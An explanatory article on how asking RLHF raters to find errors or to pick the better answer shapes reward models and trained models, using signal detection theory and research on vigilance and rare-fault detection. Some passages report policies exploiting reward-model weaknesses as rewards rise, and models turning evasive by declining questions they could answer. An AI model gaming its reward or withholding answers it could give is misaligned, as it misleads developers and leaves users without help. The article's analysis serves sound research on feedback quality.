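# Asking Raters to Find Errors or to Pick the Better Answer: Effects on Human Feedback and Trained Models

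## What raters are asked and how the answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, so that people judge its answers to be good. Developers pay people, known as raters, annotators or crowdworkers, to judge a model's answers. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better (a preference question), but they can also ask whether an answer contains errors, which ones, and where (a fault-finding question). Asking for faults might make models more truthful, because raters would catch more false claims. It might also make them evasive, because raters would find fewer errors in answers that say very little.

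Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. It opened in November 1869, ten years after digging began. A model produces three answers. The polished answer is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859, joining the Mediterranean to the Red Sea and sparing ships the long voyage around Africa." The plain answer is "It opened in 1869." The third is an abstention, "I'm not sure when the canal opened." The table gives invented but plausible responses from one rater.

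| Question put to the rater | Polished answer (1859) | Plain answer (1869) | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank these from best to worst | 1st, or 2nd if the rater notices the date | 2nd, or 1st | 3rd |
| How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | 6, or 3 if the rater notices the date | 5 | 2 |
| Does it contain a false statement? | Yes, if the rater checks | No | No |
| Mark anything false | "1859", if the rater checks | Nothing | Nothing |

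The ranking may not reflect the wrong date, because raters don't have to look it up. Asking raters about false statements does direct them to the date, but they then give the plain answer and the abstention the same label, even though only the plain answer is useful to the person asking.

### From judgments to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model built to do what users ask. About 40 contractors took part, first writing sample answers that OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and each pair records only which answer the rater placed higher. In an earlier version of the method,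 described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked only the best of four pieces of text.

The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward *r*. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

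If the reward model gives the polished answer 1.2 and the plain answer 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose the polished answer with probability 0.69. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked the polished answer and 1.17 if the rater picked the plain one. Over many comparisons, if 69 raters in 100 choose the polished answer, the difference settles near 0.8, whether they chose it because they liked the prose, because they believed the date, or without reading as far as the date.

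This formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the contractors' own sample answers to 0. Relying on differences matters for factual errors because a comparison can't record that none of the answers was acceptable, unless the developer adds a separate question. If all the answers to a question give a wrong date, one is still ranked first and gets the highest score.

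The last stage trains the policy, which is the usual name for the language model that is learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. To stop the policy from wandering into odd text that happens to please the reward model, the developers subtract a penalty for drift:

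$$\text{training reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy and π₀ the policy before this stage. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twice as likely to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is about 0.69β.

No rater reads the answers during this last stage. If raters tended to miss wrong dates in fluent prose, the reward model will tend to miss them too, and the policy gets thousands of chances to exploit this weakness. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) saw a similar effect in *AlpacaFarm*, using labels from crowdworkers who picked the output they preferred. As the policy earned higher rewards, people at first liked its answers more, but then liked them less even as the rewards kept rising. The team attributes the decline to the reward model being an imperfect estimate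 of what people want, and suspects that inconsistency among raters makes it worse. Best-of-*n* sampling and direct preference optimization each skip part of this process but still depend on what the raters recorded. The first draws many answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward, and the second trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

### Ways of asking for faults

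The least demanding way to ask raters about errors is a yes/no checklist. Ouyang and colleagues gave raters eleven yes/no items, including whether an answer failed to follow the instruction and whether it made things up, along with an overall score from 1 to 7. They used the checklist items to compare models and trained the reward model on the raters' rankings. Raters using a checklist may overlook a real fault or report one that isn't there, and they differ in how much evidence they want before they answer yes.

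A rater can also mark the span of text that contains a fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information, which applied to the whole answer. In the Suez example, the abstention has a fault only if missing information counts as one. Raters seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the team trained its factual reward model on whole sentences.

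For step-by-step work such as mathematics, a rater can read from the top and mark the first wrong step. The rater leaves later steps unlabeled because they may follow correctly from the error. For a one-sentence answer like the polished one, this is the same as asking the yes/no question.

Developers can also show raters two answers and ask which is worse. Some have asked which is more harmful. If raters can't declare a tie and they apply one fixed standard, picking the worse answer also identifies the better one. Asking for the worse answer instead of the better one can therefore produce different labels only if the wording changes what raters look for or how much weight they give it.

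Raters can also write a critique in their own words. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes spans and written critiques as richer signals, but says they are harder to collect and developers do not often use them extensively. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs.

### What else changes with the question

A developer who asks raters to find errors instead of picking the better answer usually changes five things at once, and any of them could explain a difference between the resulting models.

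The two kinds of question also differ in how many answers the rater sees. A preference question needs at least two, while most fault-finding questions concern one. A rater who sees 1859 in one answer and 1869 in the other knows that at least one is wrong, but a rater who sees only the polished answer has no such warning. In this respect, raters may detect errors better with a preference question, even though it never mentions errors.

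Instructions also differ in whether they direct raters to an answer's merits or its defects. Inviting both does not guarantee that raters will mark both equally. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, invited raters to highlight what they liked and what they disliked. The raters marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer and 0.5 liked ones.

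Marked spans also give more detail than a forced choice between two answers, which carries one bit of information. CH-Wang and colleagues estimate that they could build 10.4 training pairs from the marked spans for each pair of answers, mostly by having the model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. More training data might improve a model regardless of what the raters were thinking about, although the team warns against simply counting pairs.

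Raters asked the same question can judge differently if they are given different criteria. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* chose the output they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters written definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless, and asked them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. A rater who knows the date is wrong but values the explanation around it might rank the Suez answers in opposite orders in the two tasks.

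The last difference between the tasks is in time and pay. Raters in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) were much faster at choosing between two summaries than at writing feedback on one, and a rater who spends longer on a text has more chance to find its errors. But the difference in time can be small. CH-Wang and colleagues timed raters at 419 seconds when they only chose between two long answers, and at 455 seconds when they also marked spans and gave reasons. They think choosing alone was already slow because raters had to read both answers carefully.

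Wu and colleagues held some of these factors constant. The same workers did both tasks, at about six minutes and $1.65 per question. But raters saw one answer in the fault-finding task and four in the preference task. The preference instructions also told them to choose based on all the errors they could find, without marking them. Because raters looked for errors in both tasks, the comparison is informative about the value of writing errors down, but much less so about the value of asking for them. No study appears to have changed only what raters were asked to do and measured the effect on a trained model.

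### Facts and preferences

The date in the polished answer is wrong whoever reads it, but readers may differ on whether the sentence about the voyage around Africa is welcome or padding. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers ask raters to play three different roles without saying which. Under *extension*, raters judge as the developers would. Under *evidence*, they help establish something that holds independently of the developers, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, they decide a matter as representatives of the public, and their decision counts even if the developers disagree.

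The raters' role determines how to interpret their disagreements. If two raters differ over when the canal opened, at least one is mistaken, and the developer can consult a reference work or choose raters who know the subject. If they differ over the padding, there may be nothing to correct. Coyne recommends treating factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and tone mainly as a matter of extension, since developers have a legitimate say in their product's tone. He also recommends collecting the two kinds of judgment separately. The wording of a question can push raters towards one role. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks raters to use their knowledge, while on Coyne's reading, simply asking which output they prefer need not be a request for evidence.

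This favors fault-finding questions about factual errors, because someone can check the label, but not fault-finding questions in general. Wu and colleagues' list of errors also included "irrelevant" and "incoherent", which nobody can check in a reference work. Even a checkable fact doesn't always decide whether a model should answer. Coyne gives the example of a question about who won the 2020 US presidential election. The answer can be checked, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the model states it or declines.

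### Truthful and evasive

In the benchmarks below, a model is truthful if it makes few false claims. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, a test built from questions that many people get wrong, count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. They note that a model that replies "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions and answers both truthful and informative to 21%. Humans scored 94% and 87%. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) make the same distinction. "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, and "7 years of bad luck", in reply to a question about smashing a mirror, is informative but not truthful.

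Ouyang and colleagues' instructions are stricter, since they also require that an answer not mislead. A model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter isn't totally clear. Under the narrow definition, a rater might find nothing to mark in the vague reply, because it may contain no false statement.

An evasive model withholds a useful answer it could have given, whether by refusal, vagueness, needless hedging or irrelevant filler. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure, which is evasive only if it had good grounds to answer. A rater cannot tell evasion from fair abstention by the text alone. For example, "I'm not sure when the canal opened" is a fair reply if the model gives a different year each time it is asked, but evasive if the model reliably produces 1869 when the question is asked in another form. Lin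 and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish what knowledge a model has, and they score non-committal answers as true regardless.

Current benchmarks score abstention differently. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives it one point out of three. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has a net score that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals. It also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, separately from the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, also separates what a model knows from what it does when it does not know.

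Neither number measures evasion directly. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 60%, and its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If training then makes it decline 20 of the questions it used to get right, it makes as many false claims as before and its accuracy drops to 40%. But its hallucination rate falls to 20 out of 60, or 33%, which a developer tracking only that rate would record as progress.

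*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist, which they should decline to answer. It finds that the models that decline these questions most often also tend to decline relatively often when the concept is real.

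## Detecting a fault and comparing two answers as statistical decisions

A rater who leaves "1859" unmarked may have noticed nothing odd, or may have thought the date looked a little early but not early enough to call an error. The label is blank either way, but more time or knowledge would help in the first case and a different instruction in the second. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, and *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) used it to explain how people detect a faint light against a uniform background. The classic book on the theory is by Green and Swets (1966), and Macmillan and Creelman's textbook is now in its third edition (Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman, *Detection Theory*).

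### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that everything a rater notices about an answer combines into one number, the strength of the evidence that the answer contains a fault. This number varies among both sound and faulty answers, since some sound answers look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model for social scientists. In this model, the evidence follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread but a higher mean for faulty answers.

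Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a *d'* of 0 can't tell faulty answers from sound ones. The curves still overlap heavily at a *d'* of 1, the value that Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) use in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* to define the weakest detectable signal.

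The rater reports a fault when the evidence passes some cutoff. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the two centers to that cutoff. A rater with *c* = 0 leans neither way, and one with a positive *c* wants stronger evidence before reporting anything. (Landy measures *c* from the center of the no-signal curve instead, which gives different numbers for the same cutoff.) Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both quantities, using the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

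$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.69) is about 0.5.

Suppose a rater with *d'* = 1 checks equal numbers of sound and faulty answers. The evidence averages 0 for sound answers and 1 for faulty ones, so a rater with *c* = 0 puts the cutoff at 0.5. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the rates are

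$$H = \Phi(0.5) = 0.69, \qquad F = \Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$$

The rater is right about 69% of the answers. If the same rater becomes more cautious and moves to *c* = 1, the cutoff rises to 1.5:

$$H = \Phi(-0.5) = 0.31, \qquad F = \Phi(-1.5) = 0.07$$

The rater now misses more than two thirds of the faults, and the share of correct judgments falls to 62%, although the rater can tell faulty answers from sound ones exactly as well as before.

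A high criterion isn't always a mistake. The best cutoff depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of error costs:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left[\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies an equivalent rule to people checking AI-assisted text for unsupported statements. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 27% of answers are faulty, a rater with *d'* = 1 does best at *c* = 1. If only 10% are faulty, the best criterion is 2.2, and the rater catches fewer than one fault in twenty. This criterion maximizes the number of correct labels, but it is of little use to a developer who wants to find false claims. At that fault rate, the best criterion is 0 only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

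### Choosing between two answers

Now suppose the rater sees one sound answer and one faulty answer and has to say which is faulty. Psychologists call this a forced choice. The rater picks whichever answer looks more suspicious, and is right if the evidence against the faulty answer, $x_F$, exceeds the evidence against the sound one, $x_S$. The difference between them averages *d'*. Each number has a variance of 1, so if they vary independently the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

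$$P(\text{correct}) = P(x_F - x_S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For *d'* = 1 this is Φ(0.71), or 76%, compared with 69% for the unbiased yes/no judgment. A rater checking a single answer compares one noisy number with a cutoff half a unit from its average, while a rater choosing between two answers compares two noisy numbers whose averages are a whole unit apart. Choosing is more accurate because the gap is twice as large but the noise is only about 41% greater.

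In a forced choice, the rater also has no cutoff to set too high. A rater who is reluctant to call anything an error is equally reluctant about both answers, so the reluctance cancels out. The cautious rater who got 62% of single answers right would still get 76% of pairs right. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) recommends forced choice for this reason to researchers who simply want to measure performance.

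Two separate yes/no judgments give less information than one comparison. If the rater with *c* = 0 checks both answers in a pair independently, they flag only the faulty one in 47.8% of pairs, only the sound one in 9.5%, and both or neither in the remaining 42.7%. Settling those ties by coin toss brings the share of correct choices back to 69%. The rater had the evidence to do better, but the yes/no judgments discarded how suspicious each answer looked.

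A developer who wants absolute judgments can keep some of the advantage of comparison by asking raters how sure they are. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that each step on a confidence scale can serve as a different cutoff, giving a series of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff produces a curve. The area under it equals the share of forced choices the same person would get right, a result they trace to Green and Swets.

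The predicted gain doesn't always appear in experiments. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that studies of simple detection confirm the factor of √2, but that the factor sometimes doesn't hold when people have to tell two kinds of item apart. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analyzed 17 experiments in which people saw two stimuli one after the other, then ran one of their own. They found little support for the usual claim that such choices are unbiased, and their own experiment did not fit the √2 rule.

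Raters who read two answers in sequence could have a similar bias towards one position. If a rater with *d'* = 1 favors the first answer by one unit of evidence, the share of correct choices falls from 76% to 71%, even when the order is randomized. Language models used as judges can have this bias too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) presents each pair in both orders, which separates a preference for an answer's content from a preference for its position.

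### When raters also weigh style

All of this assumes that the rater compares the answers on whether they contain a fault. A rater asked which answer is better may spot the fault and still prefer the faulty answer.

Suppose a rater has looked up the opening of the Suez Canal and scores two of the earlier answers out of ten. The polished answer, with the wrong date, gets 4 for accuracy and 9 for style. The plain answer gets 10 for accuracy and 5 for style. If accuracy counts for 0.3 of the overall judgment and style for 0.7, the totals are

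$$\text{polished: } 0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 9 = 7.5 \qquad \text{plain: } 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5$$

The rater picks the false answer, and training this rater to spot errors would not change the choice, because the rater already knows the date is wrong. With these weights, the rater picks a false answer whenever its lead in style is more than three sevenths of its deficit in accuracy. Here the deficit is 6 points, so a lead of 2.6 would have been enough.

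Most raters are also unsure about accuracy, so weighting and noise combine. Assume that style has nothing to do with accuracy and varies from answer to answer as much as the evidence of a fault does. If the rater gives accuracy a weight *w* and style the rest, the chance of preferring the sound answer is

$$P(\text{sound answer preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{w\,d'}{\sqrt{2\,(w^2 + (1-w)^2)}}\right)$$

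With *d'* = 1 and *w* = 0.3, raters prefer the sound answer 61% of the time, slightly worse than the cautious yes/no rater. At *w* = 0.5 the figure is 69%, the same as for the unbiased yes/no rater. Under these assumptions, an overall preference identifies the faulty answer better than an unbiased yes/no check only if raters give accuracy more than half the weight. If faulty answers are also better written by more than about 0.43 standard deviations on average, raters with *w* = 0.3 will prefer the faulty answer more often than the sound one.

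These weights are invented. A developer can try to change raters' real weights through instructions. Ouyang and colleagues in effect asked for a lower *w* when they told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness while labeling training data.

### What each label records

According to Wixted, the psychologist Louis Thurstone realized in 1927 that the share of people choosing one brand over another could measure how far apart the brands were in people's minds. The Bradley-Terry formula similarly converts the share of raters choosing one answer over another into a difference between the answers' rewards, using a slightly different curve. If raters choose the sound answer 76% of the time, the rewards differ by 1.15, however good or bad both answers are.

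A fault report gives information about an answer's absolute quality, which a preference does not, but it often can't show which of two answers is better. The table shows the labels that a rater who never makes a mistake would give to each kind of pair if each of a model's answers independently had a 20% chance of being faulty.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Choice based only on accuracy | Fault report on each answer |
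|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 64% | Arbitrary | No faults, so no ranking |
| One faulty | 32% | The sound answer | One fault, so the sound answer ranks higher |
| Both faulty | 4% | The less faulty answer, or arbitrary | Two faults, and no ranking unless the rater records how serious they are |

Even with a perfect rater, yes/no fault reports rank only about a third of these pairs. For example, they can't rank the plain Suez answer against the abstention, but preferences can if raters consider usefulness.

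Absolute judgments also depend on who makes them. If two raters both have *d'* = 1, the one with *c* = 0 flags 31% of sound answers and the one with *c* = 1 flags 7%. If they check different answers, the developer may mistake a difference between the raters for a difference between the answers. In the 1940s, radiologists likewise classified the same X-rays differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that the radiologists' differing criteria partly caused it.

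*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists avoiding such differences in standards among the advantages of comparisons over numerical scores. A score can carry more information, since a scale might have 100 values while a comparison has two. But in the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons, and comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. A yes/no fault report combines a drawback of each method, since it has only two values, like a comparison, and depends on the rater's own standard, like a score.

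### Where the assumptions fail for prose

The 76% figure holds only if the evidence about the two answers varies independently. Suppose one answer says 1859, the other says 1869, and the rater relies on a single vague memory of the date. Whatever makes 1859 seem more plausible makes 1869 seem less plausible. If the two move in exactly opposite directions, the second answer adds no evidence and accuracy falls back to 69%. Shared doubts raise accuracy, because a rater who finds the topic unfamiliar may be more suspicious of both answers, and comparing them cancels that out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two pieces of evidence, forced-choice accuracy rises to 84%.

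The assumption that the evidence varies equally with and without a fault is also doubtful, because some false claims are glaring and others are subtle. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in yes/no detection the evidence often varies more when the target is present. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models judging facts over 168,000 trials and also found unequal spread in all of them, mostly more extreme than in human recognition memory.

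Unequal spread can make a change of criterion look like a change of sensitivity. Suppose the evidence for faulty answers still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with 1 for sound answers. With the cutoff at 0.5, the usual formula gives *d'* = 0.9. If the rater moves the cutoff to 1.5, it gives 1.1. A developer who had told raters to report only clear errors might conclude that the instruction had made them better at detecting errors, when it had only made them more cautious.

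The basic theory assumes that the evidence arrives as a single number, and this is the assumption that fits prose worst. In a long answer the rater has to find the fault first, and a rater who stops reading halfway will miss a later error however obvious it is. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading model of visual search in which people have two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to identify a target and another for how long they search before giving up. The basic theory has only the first threshold.

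Long answers are hard to judge even for a rater who reads everything. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, at most one of them false, and the rater judges each sentence independently with *d'* = 1 and *c* = 1. The false-alarm rate is then 7% per sentence, so the rater will flag something in 75% of entirely sound answers, compared with 81% of answers with one false sentence. A verdict of "contains an error" on the whole answer is therefore almost worthless. If the rater instead compares two such answers, one of which has a single false sentence, and goes by the most suspicious sentence in each, the rater identifies the faulty answer only 56% of the time. Recording a judgment for every sentence preserves the original sensitivity, because false alarms on other sentences don't affect the label on the false one.

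## How well people find rare faults

People miss more signals the longer they watch. As faults become rarer, people also change how much evidence they need before reporting one. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion assume that both stay fixed for a given rater, so they leave out these changes. Most research on these changes concerns radar screens, machine parts, luggage and medical images rather than text.

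### Watching and inspecting

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were trained and motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his first results in 1948.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the test in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move one step around a plain white circle every second and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call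 this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three early experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one experiment and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A phone call partway through, telling participants to try harder, also improved it sharply. But warning them beforehand to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference, and Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims doesn't prevent the decline.

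Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether tired observers become less sensitive or more reluctant to report. That year, one team found that only the criterion had risen, and another found that *d'* had fallen. The National Research Council chapter mostly supports the criterion explanation, with true losses of sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy load on memory. The 2025 review adds a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. If a rater with *d'* = 1 and *c* = 0 ignores a quarter of the answers, leaving them unmarked, the hit rate falls from 69% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 23%. The usual formulas then give *d'* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.34, as if the rater had become less sensitive and more cautious, even though the rater judges the answers they do read just as before.

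Factory inspectors do something closer to rating, because they examine one object at a time and decide whether to pass it. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), which summarizes a 2012 review of research since the 1950s, reports that error rates of 20% to 30% are common, misses outnumber false alarms, and no defect is found by every inspector. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) divides the work into searching for a possible defect and deciding whether it counts. People are less likely to do well at the search than at the decision.

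Inspectors sometimes err towards false alarms rather than misses. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. Treated as one person's rates, these figures give a *d'* of about 1.4 and a *c* of about −0.3, which means the inspectors leaned towards rejecting. That may be sensible for a nuclear weapon, where a miss could have very serious consequences. If a developer asked raters to be equally suspicious, raters no more sensitive than these inspectors would flag about a third of sound answers.

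See's study also tested whether a second inspection, guided by the first inspector's confidence, would improve the results. Early observations had suggested that it might, but inspectors can be confident when they are wrong, and the second inspection was neither effective nor efficient.

### When faults become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues made it widely known with a 2005 experiment that varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did (reported in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

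The effect also appears when people compare two things. In an experiment in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were. Showing people two items side by side therefore doesn't prevent the effect if they still have to answer yes or no.

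In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half the trials had one, and correctly passed 98% of the displays without one. When only 10% of trials had a target, they found 40% of targets and correctly passed 99.6% of the empty displays. If these figures are treated as one person's rates, *d'* is about 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, while *c* rises from about 0.9 to 1.45. Participants could tell the displays apart about equally well in both conditions, but needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare.

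The low-prevalence effect is not simply carelessness, because the formula for the best criterion gives a shift in the same direction as the participants' shift. For someone with a *d'* of 2.3, the criterion that maximizes correct answers rises by about 0.95 when prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. The participants' criterion rose by a little more than half that, though they were already too cautious at 50%.

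Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with 1% to 30% prevalence and one with 40% to 60%. They measured the difference between conditions as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the criterion, *g* was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), meaning that people were more cautious about reporting a target when targets were rare. For sensitivity, *g* was 0.13, and the interval included zero. The shift in criterion grew by about half a standard deviation with each extra ten percentage points of difference in prevalence. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

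Telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift by nearly one standard deviation. This feedback may teach them that faults are rare, and so that "no fault" is usually the right answer. Summaries at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

The size of the pooled effect is less certain than its direction. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are the more likely reason. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications didn't include enough data. But the range they predict for future studies, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely on the cautious side, so missing results would probably shrink the effect rather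 than reverse it.

### When a rare category grows wider

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of truly blue dots fell from half to 6%, participants began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. The same happened with threatening faces and with proposals for unethical experiments. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. A rater affected by it would mark more borderline statements as faults when clear faults became rare.

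Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. They analyzed data from 51 people who judged whether dots were blue, in one condition with feedback after every answer and in another without feedback. In each condition, half the dots were blue for the first 200 trials and a tenth were blue for the next 400. Once blue dots became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more dots blue if they weren't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

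Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people can monitor how often they report a fault and how often they are wrong. Take a rater with *d'* = 1 and *c* = 0. When half of 100 answers are faulty, this rater reports 50 faults and makes 31 errors, split evenly between misses and false alarms. When only ten are faulty, the rater reports 35 faults and still makes 31 errors, but 28 of them are now false alarms. A rater without feedback may notice only the drop from 50 reports to 35, worry about overlooking faults and start reporting more. A rater with feedback learns that most of their errors are false alarms, and reports fewer faults.

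People can keep habits they formed with feedback after it ends. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had the feedback condition first stayed cautious once the feedback stopped, and didn't widen the category. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found similar carry-over among novices looking for abnormal blood cells. Both novices and medical professionals in that study became more cautious with feedback, although the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group showed much of a low-prevalence effect.

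Visual search may follow the same pattern. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower rate. The 98 who received no feedback did not miss more targets at that rate, but they gave more false alarms. Cox tested the two groups in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than if the same people had been tested with and without feedback.

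Even without feedback, people can learn that faults are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point out that medical experts show the low-prevalence effect without feedback, probably because they already know how uncommon the disease is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per thousand women. Lyu and colleagues also note that concept change is most dependable where no clear standard exists. People draw the line for "blue" or "unethical" in different places, whereas almost everyone agrees on what a T looks like. The standard is somewhat clearer when people judge whether two faces match, and studies of that task without feedback have variously found a shift towards reporting more mismatches, a small shift and no shift.

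The type of fault might therefore determine whether raters become more or less willing to report faults as models improve. A rater who expects few wrong dates may stop reporting doubtful ones. A rater who looks for "misleading" statements and gets no feedback on which labels were right may start counting milder cases as the worst ones disappear. The number of reported faults could then stay level while the model improved, and the developer would underestimate the progress.

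### Asking for the most suspicious item

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have made people wait before answering, filmed them while they searched, and used eye trackers to show them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but none of these removed the effect. Having two people search the same display helped in one study but not in another.

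Changing the question did work. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) told participants to pick the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. They called this similarity search. In three experiments with about 40 people each, they found strong low-prevalence effects with the usual instructions and detected none with similarity search, although the displays were the same.

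As in any forced choice, participants don't decide how much evidence is enough to say "yes", so believing that targets are rare can't make them answer "no" when they suspect one is there. The instruction also stops them from quickly answering "nothing there" after a partial search.

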